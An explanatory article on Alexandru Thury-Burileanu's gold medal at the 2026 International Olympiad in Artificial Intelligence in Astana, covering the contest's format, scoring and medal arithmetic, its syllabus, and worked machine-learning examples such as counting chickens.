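# Alexandru Thury-Burileanu's gold medal at the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

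## Who won the medal, and when?

Alexandru Thury-Burileanu is a Romanian student who won a gold medal at the third International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a yearly contest for secondary-school students, held in Astana, Kazakhstan, from 2 to 8 August 2026. He placed 19th overall, the highest of any Romanian contestant. He attends Mircea cel Bătrân National College, a secondary school in Constanța, Romania.

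Contestants at the IOAI write programs that learn from data. The medals depend on two six-hour individual rounds, which took place on 4 and 6 August in 2026, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026). All eight students Romania sent won medals.

### An August medal and an October profile

The press reported Thury-Burileanu's gold medal within days. Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania comes in fourth at International Olympiad in AI with 8 medals*, gave his name, school and medal on 10 August, as did Bursa's *Romanian students win gold at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on information from the West University of Timișoara. Stanciuc (2026), in *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad, winning eight medals*, listed him among the three Romanian gold medallists, with his surname first,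 as Romanian schools often write names.

His rank of 19th and his place at the head of the Romanian team come from Sîrbu (2026), *Mircistul Alexandru Thury-Burileanu, medaliat cu aur la Olimpiada de Inteligență Artificială*. ("Mircist" means a pupil of Mircea cel Bătrân.) The regional public station Radio România Constanța published this profile on 7 October, two months after the contest. The profile doesn't date the olympiad, and it ends by describing in the present tense his return from his first big international competition, so readers could easily think he won the medal in October.

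According to a credit line under the profile, its text and photograph came from the Dan Voiculescu Foundation for the Development of Romania, named after a Romanian businessman and former senator. The profile doesn't mention a grant, a scholarship or coaching from the foundation. Thury-Burileanu tells Sîrbu's readers that he would like to help other young people as he was helped, but he doesn't say who helped him. The foundation's interest in a student like him is unsurprising, because it has run prizes for young people before. eMaramureș reported on a contest it organised between October 2020 and March 2021, with winners in civic, economic and political categories. Neither that contest nor the credit line is evidence that the foundation paid for anything for Thury-Burileanu.

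The credit is a reason to be cautious about the profile's tone, because an organisation that promotes young Romanians can be expected to describe them as people to watch. But the August reports confirm the medal and the school.

### What a science olympiad is

A science olympiad is an international contest in one school subject. Each country picks its best secondary-school students through national rounds, trains them and sends a small team to that year's host, where everyone attempts the same problems over a few days. In most olympiads the students compete alone, and the medals go to individuals. Organisers commonly give medals to about half the field. A gold does not mean first place, as 37 students won gold in Astana.

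The oldest of these contests, the International Mathematical Olympiad, began in Romania in 1959 with a few Eastern Bloc countries. In *Singapore Students Win 13 Gold Medals, 13 Silver Medals, 8 Bronze Medals* (2026), the Singapore Ministry of Education reported on the summer 2026 olympiads in biology, chemistry, geography, mathematics, physics, informatics and artificial intelligence. The mathematics contest drew 666 students from 117 countries and territories. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an algorithms and programming contest that began in 1989, drew 375 students from 97 countries and territories.

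The IOAI is new and has grown quickly. Nearly 200 students came to the first edition in Burgas, Bulgaria, in 2024, and 310 from 63 countries and territories came to the second in Beijing, according to The Times of Central Asia. In March 2026, after developments in the Middle East, the organisers moved the third edition from Abu Dhabi to Astana, citing safety, ease of travel, government support and the local hosts' experience.

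### Models, training data and test data

The IOI and the IOAI both involve writing code, but for different kinds of problems. In a typical IOI task, the student devises an exact procedure, such as one that finds the shortest route through a network, and the answer is right or wrong. That approach does not work for some problems, such as telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, because nobody can write down a full set of rules. In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence at the centre of the IOAI, a computer works out the rule from examples.

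The computer produces a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The model takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the word "cat". A person chooses the general form of the function, and a process called training sets the parameters.

A very small case shows how training works. Suppose the task is to estimate the price of a flat from its floor area, and the model is

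price = w × area,

with a single parameter, w. The training data are flats with known prices, say one of 40 square metres at €80,000 and one of 60 square metres at €120,000. Training starts from an arbitrary value, such as w = 1,000. The model then gives €40,000 and €60,000, which are both too low. The computer turns the size of the mistake into one number, the loss, often by squaring each error and taking the average. Next it calculates whether raising or lowering w would reduce the loss, changes w a little in that direction, and starts again. In symbols, each step replaces w with

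w − η × dL/dw,

where L is the loss, dL/dw is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. With a suitable η, w settles at 2,000 after enough rounds, and both prices come out right. The large models of today have millions or billions of parameters in place of one, but most of them learn by versions of this same loop.

Getting the training examples right proves little, however. A program that stored the two flats in a table would reproduce their prices perfectly but have no answer for a flat of 50 square metres. Models with many parameters can fail in a similar way, by fitting the peculiarities of their training examples and then doing badly on new ones. This is called overfitting. The remedy is to judge the model only on test data, a separate set of examples held back from training. At the IOAI, students train their models on one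 set of examples, and the organisers score the models on examples that were not used in training.

A model can be trained without a list of correct answers. A month before the event, the 2026 contestants received a practice task in which they had to train a model to steer a delivery robot around obstacles to a package and then to the right address. A common method for such problems is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts its parameters to favour the actions that brought higher rewards.

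A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text. During training, it receives a passage and calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next, and its parameters are adjusted to make the actual next piece more probable. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing a passage. To write an answer, it produces one piece, adds that to the text so far, and repeats the calculation. ChatGPT, which Thury-Burileanu mentions in a warning about relying too much on such tools, is a chat service that runs on large language models. These models can also write the sort of code that IOAI tasks require, and in 2026 the olympiad opened a separate AI Models Track, IOAI², for AI systems.

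### His record before Astana

Thury-Burileanu first experimented with AI at 11, Sîrbu reports, when he had been watching videos online and tried to write programs that could learn to play video games on their own. Reinforcement learning is the usual technique for this, but the profile does not name the one he used or describe how well the programs played. He returned to the subject in 11th grade, when AI was advancing fast and he had the knowledge he had lacked as a child.

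He probably returned to AI less than a year before winning the gold medal. In October 2026 he was still in school, and his next goal was admission to a university abroad. If he was then in 12th grade, the last year of Romanian secondary school, he had started 11th grade, the year he returned to AI, in September 2025.

He was already an experienced programming competitor before he turned to machine learning in earnest. According to the profile, he won silver medals and honourable mentions at Romania's National Olympiad in Informatics between 2024 and 2026. He also won a gold medal and a second prize at AcadNet, a national olympiad in applied computing, in 2025 and 2026. He therefore had years of practice in at least some of the skills he needed in Astana, above all writing correct code under time pressure.

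His only earlier international medal in the profile, also in informatics, is a bronze from the 2025 International Zhautykov Olympiad, a mathematics, physics and computer science contest in Almaty, Kazakhstan. Сизов (2026), in *Schoolchildren of Kyrgyzstan won two gold, three silver, and six bronze medals*, put the following year's edition at more than 600 students from 16 countries. He had therefore already competed at a large international olympiad before Astana, which the profile describes as his first big international competition. However, the Zhautykov olympiad drew students from far fewer countries than the Astana contest and divided them among three subjects.

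He won silver at the 2026 National AI Olympiad, then finished ahead of all the other Romanians at the international contest. Such a difference can arise because a contest with only a few problems separates strong students imprecisely, and one task that suits a contestant can move that person many places. The profile also lists him in Romania's reduced national squads for artificial intelligence, informatics and AcadNet in 2026, the groups from which the country picks its teams.

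### How many students competed

Published figures for the Astana field range from 435 students to more than 500, and from 95 countries to 131. Much of the variation in the country figures seems to come from counting at different stages. IOAI (2026) announced 103 countries and territories when registration closed, and Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) still used that number after the event. During the contest week, The Times of Central Asia and *Astana Hosts IOAI 2026* (2026), on the host city's website, Astana.kz, gave 106. The best supported figure is 108, which was the usual one afterwards. Dumitrescu got it from Robert Mihai Colca, one of the Romanian team's coordinators, and organisers and officials in several other countries also reported it. The outlier of 131, in Radio Moldova's *Moldovan students win three medals at the International Artificial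 Intelligence Olympiad* (2026), looks like a count of accredited countries. Before the event, the IOAI had put those at more than 130, many of which did not send a team.

The number of students is less certain, and the reported figure of 500 is best treated as approximate. The Times of Central Asia and Astana.kz reported more than 500 students, and Stanciuc around 500. Safin (2026), in *IOAI 2026*, gave about 500 as the total for participants, mentors and jury members, which would put the number of students well below that. But more than 120 teams had registered, each with an adult leader, so the true total of students and adults should be nearer 600.

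The exact counts lie closer together:

- 466 competitors, from the Philippine organisers, in AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int'l AI Olympiad debut* (2026);
- 471 students in the individual contest, from Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *7 Vietnamese students win medals at International AI Olympiad*, whose report relied on Vietnam's education ministry;
- 471 contestants again, from the Chinese outlet Ziniu News, in 紫牛新闻's *历史突破！南外学子获国际人工智能奥林匹克竞赛金牌* (2026);
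- 473 students, from Turkey's state research council, in TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

All four sources give 108 countries or teams. A few late withdrawals could explain the differences between their other figures. The figure of 471 is the best supported, since it appears in reports from two countries and one report uses it specifically for the individual contest.

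The Singapore Ministry of Education gave a lower figure, 440 participants from 95 countries. The other 31 students and 13 countries may well have taken part through the Global AI Talent Empowerment initiative (GAITE), which lets countries with little olympiad experience enter a simplified contest with its own scoreboard and awards. The medal totals fit this explanation. The organisers gave out 37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze medals, 220 in all, which is exactly half of 440. Many olympiads award gold to a twelfth of the field, silver to a sixth and bronze to a quarter. Those shares come to 36.7, 73.3 and 110 for 440 students, but 39.3, 78.5 and 117.8 for 471. It therefore seems likely that 440 students competed for the main medals and about 30 more entered the GAITE contest. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the ministry does not explain its figure and the IOAI announcement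 gives no number of GAITE entrants.

The choice of total makes little difference to Thury-Burileanu's result, since 19th place is in the top 4.3 per cent of 440 students and the top 4.0 per cent of 471.

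## How does the olympiad work, and how good is 19th place?

The significance of a place in the top 5 per cent depends on who enters the contest and how the organisers score the work. Both have changed at the IOAI since the first edition in 2024.

### From Burgas to Singapore

Five Bulgarians started the olympiad: Lora Dineva, Elena Marinova, Rositsa Dekova, Aleksandar Velinov and Iva Gumnishka. IOAI (2025) lists them in its regulations, together with the LERAI Foundation. The foundation, a Bulgarian non-profit set up in December 2023, owns the olympiad's name and manages its contracts and money. Marinova was the first chair of the board and still held the post in June 2026.

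The first edition took place in Burgas in August 2024, eight months after the foundation was created. It drew 41 teams from 32 countries and territories, including Romania. It had a Scientific Round on machine learning, language and images, and a Practical Round on AI and the arts. Medals in the Scientific Round went to whole teams. IOAI's *2024 Results & awards* lists Letovo, a team from a Moscow school, first with a score of 99.04, ahead of a Polish team with 75.93. The organisers began giving medals to individuals in 2025, so Astana was only the second edition with individual medals.

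NTU Singapore's *NTU-trained high schoolers win big at International Olympiad in AI* (2025) gives 284 contestants for the Beijing edition, while The Times of Central Asia reports 310. The other 26 may have entered the simplified GAITE contest, as about 30 students seem to have done in Astana. Using the lower counts, the field grew 55 per cent in a year, from 284 to 440. The number of countries and territories rose faster, from 63 to 108. Much of the growth therefore came from countries that had not competed in Beijing, so competition for gold may not have increased as much as the number of contestants.

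The Kazakh hosts had four months to prepare, according to Safin. The next olympiad will be in Singapore from 4 to 10 July 2027. Nanyang Technological University and the national programme AI Singapore will host it jointly, according to the university's news service (NTU Singapore, 2026).

The IOAI is easy to confuse with the International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO), a separate and much smaller contest, partly because both have links to UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science. UNESCO was patron of the IOAI in 2026, and IRCAI, the research centre that runs the IAIO, works under its auspices. The second IAIO ended in Ljubljana, Slovenia, on 27 February 2026, with 98 students from 24 countries and nine gold medals, according to IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026). IAIO contestants answer theoretical questions in mathematics, logic, physics and data science,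 then write programs for sustainability problems.

### Home tasks and two days in the hall

A country may enter up to two teams of four at the IOAI, which is why Romania had eight students in Astana. In the Individual Contest, team members work separately and may not communicate. The contest rules for Beijing limited entry to secondary-school students under 20 who lived in the country they represented (IOAI, 2025).

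Because of the limit of eight students per country, the ninth-best student in China or Russia cannot enter, however good. Thury-Burileanu therefore came 19th among the best few from each country, rather than among all the students in the world who might have done well.

The olympiad starts with a round that contestants do at home. In 2026 it ran from 1 to 15 July, according to IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026), the slides for a meeting on 30 June. The organisers set three home tasks in 2025 and plan to set three in 2027, none of which count towards the final results.

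The home tasks are still worth a student's time because the first day of the contest builds on them. In 2025, the three tasks of Individual Contest 1 extended the home tasks, while Individual Contest 2 had two or three tasks that were new to everyone. IOAI's *Call For Tasks* keeps the same order for 2027. NTU Singapore reports that contestants in Astana had six tasks over the two days, which suggests three a day. The first day therefore favours students who have studied the home tasks thoroughly, with whatever teachers and tools they have, while the second favours those who can handle unfamiliar problems. Even so, Singapore's team, which had trained with university staff since May, fell short of expectations on the first day and recovered on the second.

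According to IOAI's *Schedule* for Astana, contestants had a compulsory practice round on the morning of 3 August and competed from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on 4 and 6 August. On contest days, their team leaders began translating the tasks at 6 a.m. The closing ceremony was on 7 August.

The translation session creates a security problem, because for three hours the adults know the tasks and their students do not. In 2025 the organisers therefore quarantined the adults. Team leaders gave up their phones and laptops for the session and worked on the host's machines, which could access only a translation website. They also signed a promise not to reveal the tasks before the contest ended. The students were not quarantined and could use their own devices until the contest began. For languages the website did not support, the leaders corrected a draft by GPT-4, a language model from the American company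 OpenAI.

A leader could still have slipped a hint into the translated text. The IOAI rules therefore banned extra information in translations, set penalties for teams that added any, and called for the translations to be published after the contest. During the contest, every student could read the English original on screen and the translations on paper.

### Equipment and permitted AI help

In Beijing, all contestants used identical laptops and had the same access to a graphics processing unit (GPU) with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, so it trains most modern models much faster than an ordinary processor. Equal hardware matters because a student with more computing power could train a larger model or try more versions of it.

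The students wrote their programs in a web-based notebook, which runs code in short pieces and shows the result of each. They could consult a translation site, Hugging Face (where developers share models and data), and the websites of the Python programming language and its main machine-learning libraries, but they could not log in or post questions. They could not download pretrained models but could use the few that came with the installed software.

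IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025) explains some of the choices. An earlier version allowed GitHub, where programmers store code, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's technical questions. The scientific committee removed both to make it harder for students to carry code from the home round into the hall. It turned down a request for arXiv, a site for research papers, because some papers include code and nobody would have time to read them properly. It also left out software libraries that choose and tune a model automatically.

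Under the final 2025 rules, contestants could use one AI assistant, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, with at most 4,000 tokens per query. A token is a word or piece of a word, so 4,000 tokens is roughly 3,000 English words. The rules prohibited every other chatbot and coding assistant. In May 2025 the committee had promised "ChatGPT 4o", the name of a larger model, and had suggested using it to improve code, find bugs and ask questions. It had excluded DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that works through a problem at length before answering, and anything more advanced, as too powerful for the olympiad's educational aims.

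These details are from 2025. For Astana in 2026, the organisers covered language models, permitted websites, software libraries and hardware in a technical appendix to the contest rules. The slides from the June meeting list those headings but don't name a model, so it is unclear whether Thury-Burileanu had AI help or, if he did, whether it was GPT-4o-mini.

Contestants in Beijing could submit solutions as they worked and received a provisional score each time. That score was calculated on validation data, a set of examples separate from the test data that decided the final result. Contestants also saw the baseline's score and the best score anyone else had reached so far, but not their own rank. A student who keeps adjusting a model to raise its provisional score may overfit in another way, by fitting the model to peculiarities of the validation examples. The model then does worse on the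 test data.

Students can make many attempts in six hours if each is short. For 2027 the committee is asking for tasks that run in under ten minutes on a T4, a modest GPU, so that students spend their time working on the problem instead of waiting for the machine.

### From a raw result to points

The tasks use different measures of success. One may count the share of photographs that a model labels correctly, while another uses a score for the quality of a translation, and the two cannot simply be added. The organisers therefore convert each result to a common scale on which a task is worth at most 100 points. The formula in the 2025 rules is

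Norm_Score = (Submission_Score − Min_Score) / (Max_Score − Min_Score) × 100.

Submission_Score is the contestant's raw result, and Min_Score is the result of the baseline, a simple solution that usually comes with the task. Max_Score is the greater of two numbers:

- 0.9 times the result of an almost optimal solution by the scientific committee;
- the best raw result of any contestant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task uses accuracy, the share of correct answers. The baseline gets 0.60, the best contestant 0.90 and the committee's solution 0.95. Since 0.9 × 0.95 is only 0.855, the best contestant sets the maximum. A student with 0.84 then receives

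(0.84 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) × 100 = 0.24 / 0.30 × 100 = 80 points.

The best contestant receives 100 points, and anyone who only matches the baseline receives none. Points measure improvement over the baseline, so a student who gets 70 per cent of the answers right can earn only 33 points.

When the best contestant's result sets the maximum, everyone else's points depend on that result. Had it been 0.98 instead of 0.90, the same 0.84 would have earned 0.24 / 0.38 × 100, or 63.2 points. The students' order on that task would stay the same, but their overall ranking could change. In the following example, also invented, students A and B have raw results of 0.84 and 0.78 on the first task, and 50 and 67 points from a second.

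| | Task 1 points if the best result is 0.90 | Total | Task 1 points if the best result is 0.98 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 80.0 | 130.0 | 63.2 | 113.2 |
| Student B | 60.0 | 127.0 | 47.4 | 114.4 |

A is ahead in the first case and B in the second, although their own results are the same in both. One outstanding result on a task narrows the gaps between all the other students on it, so the task counts for less in ranking them. A student in 19th place can therefore gain or lose a few positions depending on the top result on a single task.

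The committee's solution matters when all the contestants do badly. If the best of them reached only 0.80 in the example, the maximum would be 0.855, and that student would receive 78.4 points instead of 100. This safeguard does not work on every task. With a baseline of 0.60 and a committee solution of 0.65, nine-tenths of the committee's result is 0.585. That is below the baseline, so the best contestant sets the maximum, even with a result only slightly above it.

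This calculation did not include the AI systems in the 2026 IOAI² track. The track's rules (IOAI, 2026) provided for a separate ranking, with points relative to the best AI result on each task.

### The Team Challenge and GAITE

The Team Challenge takes a different form each year. In 2024 the teams used AI tools to design a cover and a music video for a song by a Bulgarian pop star. In 2026 they programmed robots from the company Galbot. All teams took part in a simulation on 3 August, and the ten best then practised with real robots and competed in a final on 7 August. Safin lists awards for New Zealand, Hong Kong and Brazil.

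GAITE runs at the same time as the Individual Contest. Under the 2025 rules, its tasks were similar to the Individual Contest's on the first day and simpler on the second, and contestants could ask for hints on both days. The best contestants received awards at three levels instead of medals. Under the IOAI regulations, GAITE is open to countries that have not taken part in the IOAI before. They must move to the main contest within five years and cannot go back to GAITE afterwards.

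GAITE probably accounts for the gap between the Singapore Ministry of Education's figure of 440 students and the totals of around 470 elsewhere. The June slides list only 7 countries and territories in GAITE, not the 13 needed to get from the ministry's 95 countries to the usual 108, but the organisers were still letting countries switch between the two contests at that point. The medal rules are firmer evidence.

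### The medal arithmetic

The organisers set the medal cutoffs by rank. Under the 2025 rules, the gold cutoff is the highest score that gives gold to at least one-twelfth of the contestants. The silver cutoff is the highest score at which at least a quarter win gold or silver, and the bronze cutoff is the highest at which at least half win a medal. The ratio of gold to silver to bronze medals is therefore about 1:2:3. These fractions include only students in the Individual Contest, not GAITE entrants.

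The words "at least" mean that fractions round up. For 440 contestants the rule gives exactly the totals that AlphaGalileo and Nguyen and Nguyen report for Astana. The other published counts of students give different totals, if no one ties at a boundary:

| Contestants | Gold | Silver | Bronze | All medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 37 | 73 | 110 | 220 |
| 466 | 39 | 78 | 116 | 233 |
| 471 | 40 | 78 | 118 | 236 |
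| 473 | 40 | 79 | 118 | 237 |

The rule also limits how many contestants there could have been. The organisers gave out 220 medals, so if the 2025 rule still applied in Astana, at most 440 students were competing for them. With 441, half would be 220.5, and the organisers would have had to give out at least 221 medals. A tie at the boundary would have added medals, which would put the number of contestants below 440.

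In a field of 440 without ties, gold covers 1st to 37th place, silver 38th to 110th and bronze 111th to 220th. These ranges are consistent with AlphaGalileo's report that a student from the Philippines came 80th and won silver. That result is only weak evidence for them, though, because 80th place would also have won silver in a field of 471, where silver would have covered 41st to 118th.

### Where 19th place stands

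Under the 2025 rules, the three students with the highest totals receive trophies as well as medals. Safin reports that the top three in Astana were Artem Gorokhov of Russia, Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan and Shao Zixi of China.

Thury-Burileanu came 16 places behind Shao, exactly in the middle of the 37 gold medallists. Another 18 students could have overtaken him and he would still have won gold, so by rank his medal was secure, though he was not close to a trophy.

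His rank alone doesn't show how secure his position was in points, because the gaps between places can be small or large. In the 2024 team results, first and second place were 23 points apart, but only 0.17 points separated the last team to win gold (64.86) from the first to win silver (64.69). That was a different contest with far fewer entries, but many places could also fall within a few points of each other in a field of 440.

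His score and the lowest score that earned gold would help show how good 19th place is, but neither Bursa's report nor Sîrbu's profile gives them. The 2025 rules provided for the full scoreboard to appear on the IOAI website. The equivalent for Astana would also confirm his rank, for which Sîrbu's profile is the only source. Because 37 golds were awarded, his medal puts him in the top 37 whatever his exact place.

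## What did contestants have to solve?

Each contestant in Astana had six tasks, three on each of two days. Yevgeny Shkumat, a bronze medallist from Belarus, described the format in BelTA's *Medals in AI. How Belarus prepares winners of international Olympiads* and said the hardest part for him was probably managing his nerves.

The examples below come mainly from the 2025 contest in Beijing, so they are not the problems Thury-Burileanu solved. They are a reasonable stand-in because the organisers told AI developers, in IOAI's *AI Model Track*, to expect 2026 problems "of a similar nature" to those of 2025, on topics from the 2026 syllabus.

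### The syllabus

The olympiad's scientific committee revises the syllabus every year. The 2026 version (IOAI, 2025) has four parts, and any topic it doesn't list is out of scope. It labels each topic as theory, practice or both. Theory means contestants should understand how a method works, and practice means they should know when to use it and be able to run it in code. Adam, a popular method for adjusting a model's parameters, is a practice topic, so contestants need to use it sensibly but don't have to explain how it works inside.

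| Part of the syllabus | Entries | Practice only |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational skills and classical machine learning | 25 | 14 |
| Neural networks and deep learning | 18 | 7 |
| Computer vision | 10 | 9 |
| Natural language processing and audio | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 35 |

Another 24 entries require both theory and practice. The only one labelled as pure theory is underfitting and overfitting.

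Classical machine learning covers methods that are older than today's large neural networks and still work well on tables of numbers. Linear regression is the flat-price model from earlier, usually with several inputs instead of one. Logistic regression handles yes-or-no questions. It adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and turns the sum z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 3 gives about 0.95. The list also includes k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new example the most common label among the most similar training examples, and k-means, which sorts unlabelled examples into groups.

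A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the results through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. This part of the syllabus ends with transformers, the design behind large language models, in which the network calculates how much weight to give every other word in the passage when it processes each word.

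The basic operation in computer vision is convolution, which slides a small set of weights across an image, multiplying them by the pixel values at each position and adding the results. For example, applying the weights −1 and +1 to a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 10, 200 and 200 gives 0, 190 and 0, where the 190 marks the edge between dark and light. A vision network learns many such sets of weights, called filters, and its later layers combine edges into shapes. Contestants need to know the theory of convolution, but they need only practical knowledge of the other nine vision topics, which include finding objects in a picture and generating new images.

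To process language, a program first splits text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words with similar uses tend to get similar lists. Contestants usually start with a model such as BERT, which has already been trained on a large amount of text, and train it further on examples for their task. This is called fine-tuning. The syllabus also includes pretrained models for speech and other sound.

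The syllabus does not include reinforcement learning, although the slides for the organisers' June meeting listed it among topics to prepare. The practice task with the delivery robot did not necessarily require it. If a task comes with examples of good moves, a contestant can train a model to imitate them, much like training a model to label photographs.

### Mathematics and Python

The syllabus has no mathematics section, but its theory topics depend on three branches of mathematics. The first is linear algebra, because a layer of a neural network mostly multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers.

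Calculus comes in because training requires the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Networks have many layers, so the computer works backwards through them with the chain rule, a procedure called backpropagation. The flat-price model has only one layer, but it shows the calculation. For a flat of 40 square metres that costs €80,000, a weight of w = 1,000 gives a predicted price y of €40,000. With a squared error L = (y − 80,000)², the chain rule gives

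dL/dw = dL/dy × dy/dw = 2 × (40,000 − 80,000) × 40 = −3,200,000.

The minus sign means that a higher w would reduce the loss, so training raises it.

Models that choose between categories require probability. Their usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one example equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 but 2.30 if p is 0.1, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one.

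Romanian schools teach matrices and derivatives in the 11th grade of their mathematics-heavy streams, the year in which Thury-Burileanu returned to AI.

Contestants program in Python, using free libraries for most of the routine work. NumPy and Pandas store and rearrange data, scikit-learn provides classical machine-learning methods, and PyTorch builds and trains neural networks. According to IOAI's GitHub page for the Beijing contest, all contestants there had Python 3.12.7 and the same fixed list of packages, and could not install others.

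### How these tasks differ from informatics problems

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) sets three tasks in five hours on each of two days, according to its *Contest Rules*. The IOAI has almost the same timetable, but what counts as a solution is quite different.

In a simple informatics-style problem, a program receives the positions of houses along a straight road and must find the smallest distance between any two. The obvious method compares every pair. With 1,000 houses that is about 500,000 comparisons, which a computer makes almost instantly. With 200,000 houses it is about 20 billion, which would take 20 seconds at a billion comparisons a second, so the program fails if the limit is two seconds. A better program sorts the houses by position and compares only neighbours, which takes a few million steps. The closest two houses must be neighbours in the sorted order, so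 a contestant can prove that this program is correct before submitting it.

The slower program also earns points at the IOI, but fewer. At the 2025 contest, each problem had between 2 and 12 subtasks with their own points, according to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), so a program that handles only short inputs can earn part of the 100 points. Contestants could submit up to 50 times per problem, and their best result on each subtask counted. A program passes a test only if it gives an acceptable answer within the time and memory limits. A computer now checks this, but until 1994 a human evaluator sat at the contestant's machine and typed in the test data, according to the IOI's page on past contests.

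Contestants cannot prove that a program that recognises chickens is correct. It will get some photographs wrong, and they can only estimate how many. IOAI contestants therefore need to design fair experiments on their own programs, a skill that informatics contests hardly test. To choose between two models, for example, they have to work out which will do better on data they have not seen.

The contrast may soon become less sharp. For 2027, IOAI has asked for more theoretical tasks, including pen-and-paper ones, which could have exact answers.

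### The six tasks of 2025

IOAI's data page for the Beijing contest lists six individual tasks, each with a statement, training data, test data and a reference solution. The GitHub page also names the people who set them. The table's last column is an interpretation of the task titles.

| Task | Set by | What the title suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | A team from Peking University | Interpreting radar signals |
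| Chicken Counting | A team from Shenzhen University | Counting the birds in a picture |
| Concepts | Alham Aji | Working with the meanings of words |
| Restroom Icon Matching | A team from Beihang University | Pairing toilet signs that belong together |
| Antique Painting Authentication | Dong Yixi of DP Technology | Telling genuine old paintings from imitations |
| Pixel Efficiency | Kirill Fedyanin | Recognising images from as few pixels as possible |

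The first three tasks were probably set on the first day, because the rules put extensions of the home tasks on that day and Chicken Counting was one of them. At least four of the six titles suggest tasks involving images, so a contestant who knew only language models would have struggled in Beijing.

The home task that led to Chicken Counting was Satellite Weather Forecasting, set by Evgenii Tsymbalov. Both tasks can use a similar kind of network, which takes in an image and returns a grid of numbers, such as the expected rainfall at each point on a map or the number of birds in each part of a photograph. If that was the intended link, students who understood why their weather model worked could adapt it within minutes, while those who had only tuned it to raise the score had to start again. The first round in Astana also developed themes from preparatory tasks, according to The Times of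 Central Asia's *International Olympiad* page.

One of the organisers' criteria for a good task is "hammer resistance". A hammer is a general-purpose method that a contestant can apply without thinking about the problem. Three tasks in the community collection *awesome ioai tasks* illustrate the criterion. They seem to be from the first olympiad, because they cover the same three fields as its scientific round, which gave teams a month at home and eight hours on site, according to IOAI's *2024 Tasks*.

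In the machine-learning task, every example in the data was a matrix of numbers. Contestants had to produce the best features, which are the quantities a model receives as input, for a fixed model. They could not swap in a larger model, so all the improvement had to come from their understanding of the data.

In the language task, contestants had to fine-tune a language model on enciphered text in an unknown language. A pretrained model normally helps because it has already learned the patterns of languages such as English or Chinese, but a cipher hides the familiar words. The text still has structure, though. If the cipher replaces each letter with a fixed symbol, for example, the symbols for common letters are still common and repeated words still repeat, so contestants can look for ways to preserve or recover those patterns.

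The vision task involved getting SDXL-mini, an image generator, to produce a zebra. This requires some knowledge of how such a model turns words into a picture, which the usual exercise of sorting photographs into categories doesn't teach.

### Counting chickens, step by step

The following simplified version of Chicken Counting shows how a contestant might work through a task. The photographs and numbers are invented. The method is a common way to count crowded objects and isn't taken from the committee's reference solution.

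Suppose a contestant receives 200 photographs of barns in which somebody has put a dot on every chicken. The hidden test set contains other photographs without dots, and the contestant's program must return the number of chickens in each.

The mean absolute error is a reasonable measure of success. It is the average difference between the predicted and true counts across all the photographs, ignoring whether each prediction was too high or too low. An error of 4 means that the program is wrong by four birds on average. Lower is better, so the organisers would have to convert the error into a number that rises with accuracy before applying their scoring formula.

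IOAI tasks come with code that loads the data, a baseline solution and a function that calculates the score, so contestants begin with a program that runs. The crudest baseline for this task ignores the photographs and always predicts the average count from the training pictures. If they average 45 chickens, it predicts 45 every time, which is badly wrong for a barn that is nearly empty or very crowded but right for an average one.

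A more serious attempt would train a neural network to predict the number of birds in a photograph. It would probably beat the constant answer, but it would have little training data. If the contestant sets aside 40 photographs for checking, 160 remain, each labelled with a count but not with the birds' locations. The network may learn to give whiter photographs higher counts, because crowded barns tend to look whiter, and then overestimate the count in any barn with white walls.

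**The idea.** The dots contain much more information than the totals. The contestant can turn them into a density map, a grid laid over the photograph in which the numbers add up to the count. Each chicken contributes exactly 1, spread over a few neighbouring cells. In one row of five cells, two birds standing close together might look like this:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Sum |
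|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chicken | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second chicken | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Density map | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |

The network now learns to predict the whole map, and the program adds up the cells to get the count. U-Net, which is on the syllabus, suits this task because it returns a value for every point of an image. With a grid of 64 by 64 cells, 160 photographs provide 655,360 numbers to learn from instead of 160. Neighbouring cells are similar, so the real gain in information is smaller, but still large.

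The network can also count chickens in a barn with more of them than any in the training data, because it learns what a chicken looks like in one small area. When two birds overlap, a program that draws a box around each animal may merge them into one, while the density map can still add up to 2.

Suppose the contestant tests the new program on four of the photographs set aside, and it does well on all but the most crowded one, where it misses nine birds. The contestant looks at the picture and sees that the missed birds are at the far end of the barn and appear very small. The training photographs contain few birds of that size. One remedy is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Here the contestant could add shrunken copies, so that the network trains on more small chickens.

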